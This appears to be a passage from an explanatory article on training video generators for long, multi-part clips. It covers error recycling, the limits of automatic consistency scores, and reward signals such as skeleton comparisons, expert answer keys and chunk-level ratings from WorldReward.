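These automatic scores call for caution because a still subject is easy to keep consistent, and only three of the 14 single-scene videos contained substantial motion after training, compared with two before. Li and colleagues found that a video repeating one five-second clip 50 times scored 98.5 for consistency and 71.9 for image quality, slightly better than their method on both. They report no human ratings.

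The evidence that recycled errors caused the improvement is stronger. In a shorter training run, consistency was 66.7 for the original model and 94.7 for the full method, but only 73.8 without errors in the first frame. The errors also had to be the generator's own. Image quality was 57.0 with those errors and 45.2 with artificial blur, sharpening and colour shifts instead.

Error recycling mainly repairs visible damage such as blur and shifting colours. If one of two road workers vanishes cleanly at the end of a part, the next part starts from a sharp picture of one worker, so there is no visible damage to repair. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related failure in the version for changing scenes, where a character who leaves the picture can return as someone else. The method can also treat an unusual visual style as an error and change its colours.

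### Feedback that could catch these errors

Li and colleagues trained a version of their model on dance videos from TikTok, but didn't use the footage to compute a reward. This version receives a moving skeleton that shows where the limbs should go, so it doesn't need to have learned the dance. A user who types only "bird dance" still needs a recording to extract the skeleton from. A program could instead compare the movements in a generated clip with such a recording and base the reward on the difference, much as PhysRVG does for the paths of balls.

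For scientific prompts, an expert could write the answer key instead of judging every clip. Once a chemist has noted that bubbles should rise from the sodium, a rater without that knowledge can look for them. WorldRewardBench doesn't supply such expertise, and a VLM wrote most of WorldReasonBench's key.

Developers have begun to collect judgements of separate parts of longer clips. *WorldReward* (2026) describes a reward model for video generators that follow camera commands. Its developers made 50,000 pairs of videos, divided them into 150,000 chunks and selected about 100,000 of these for annotation and training. Scoring chunks separately could direct training to the part that looks wrong, but in a chain of clips, an error may become visible well after the part in which it began.
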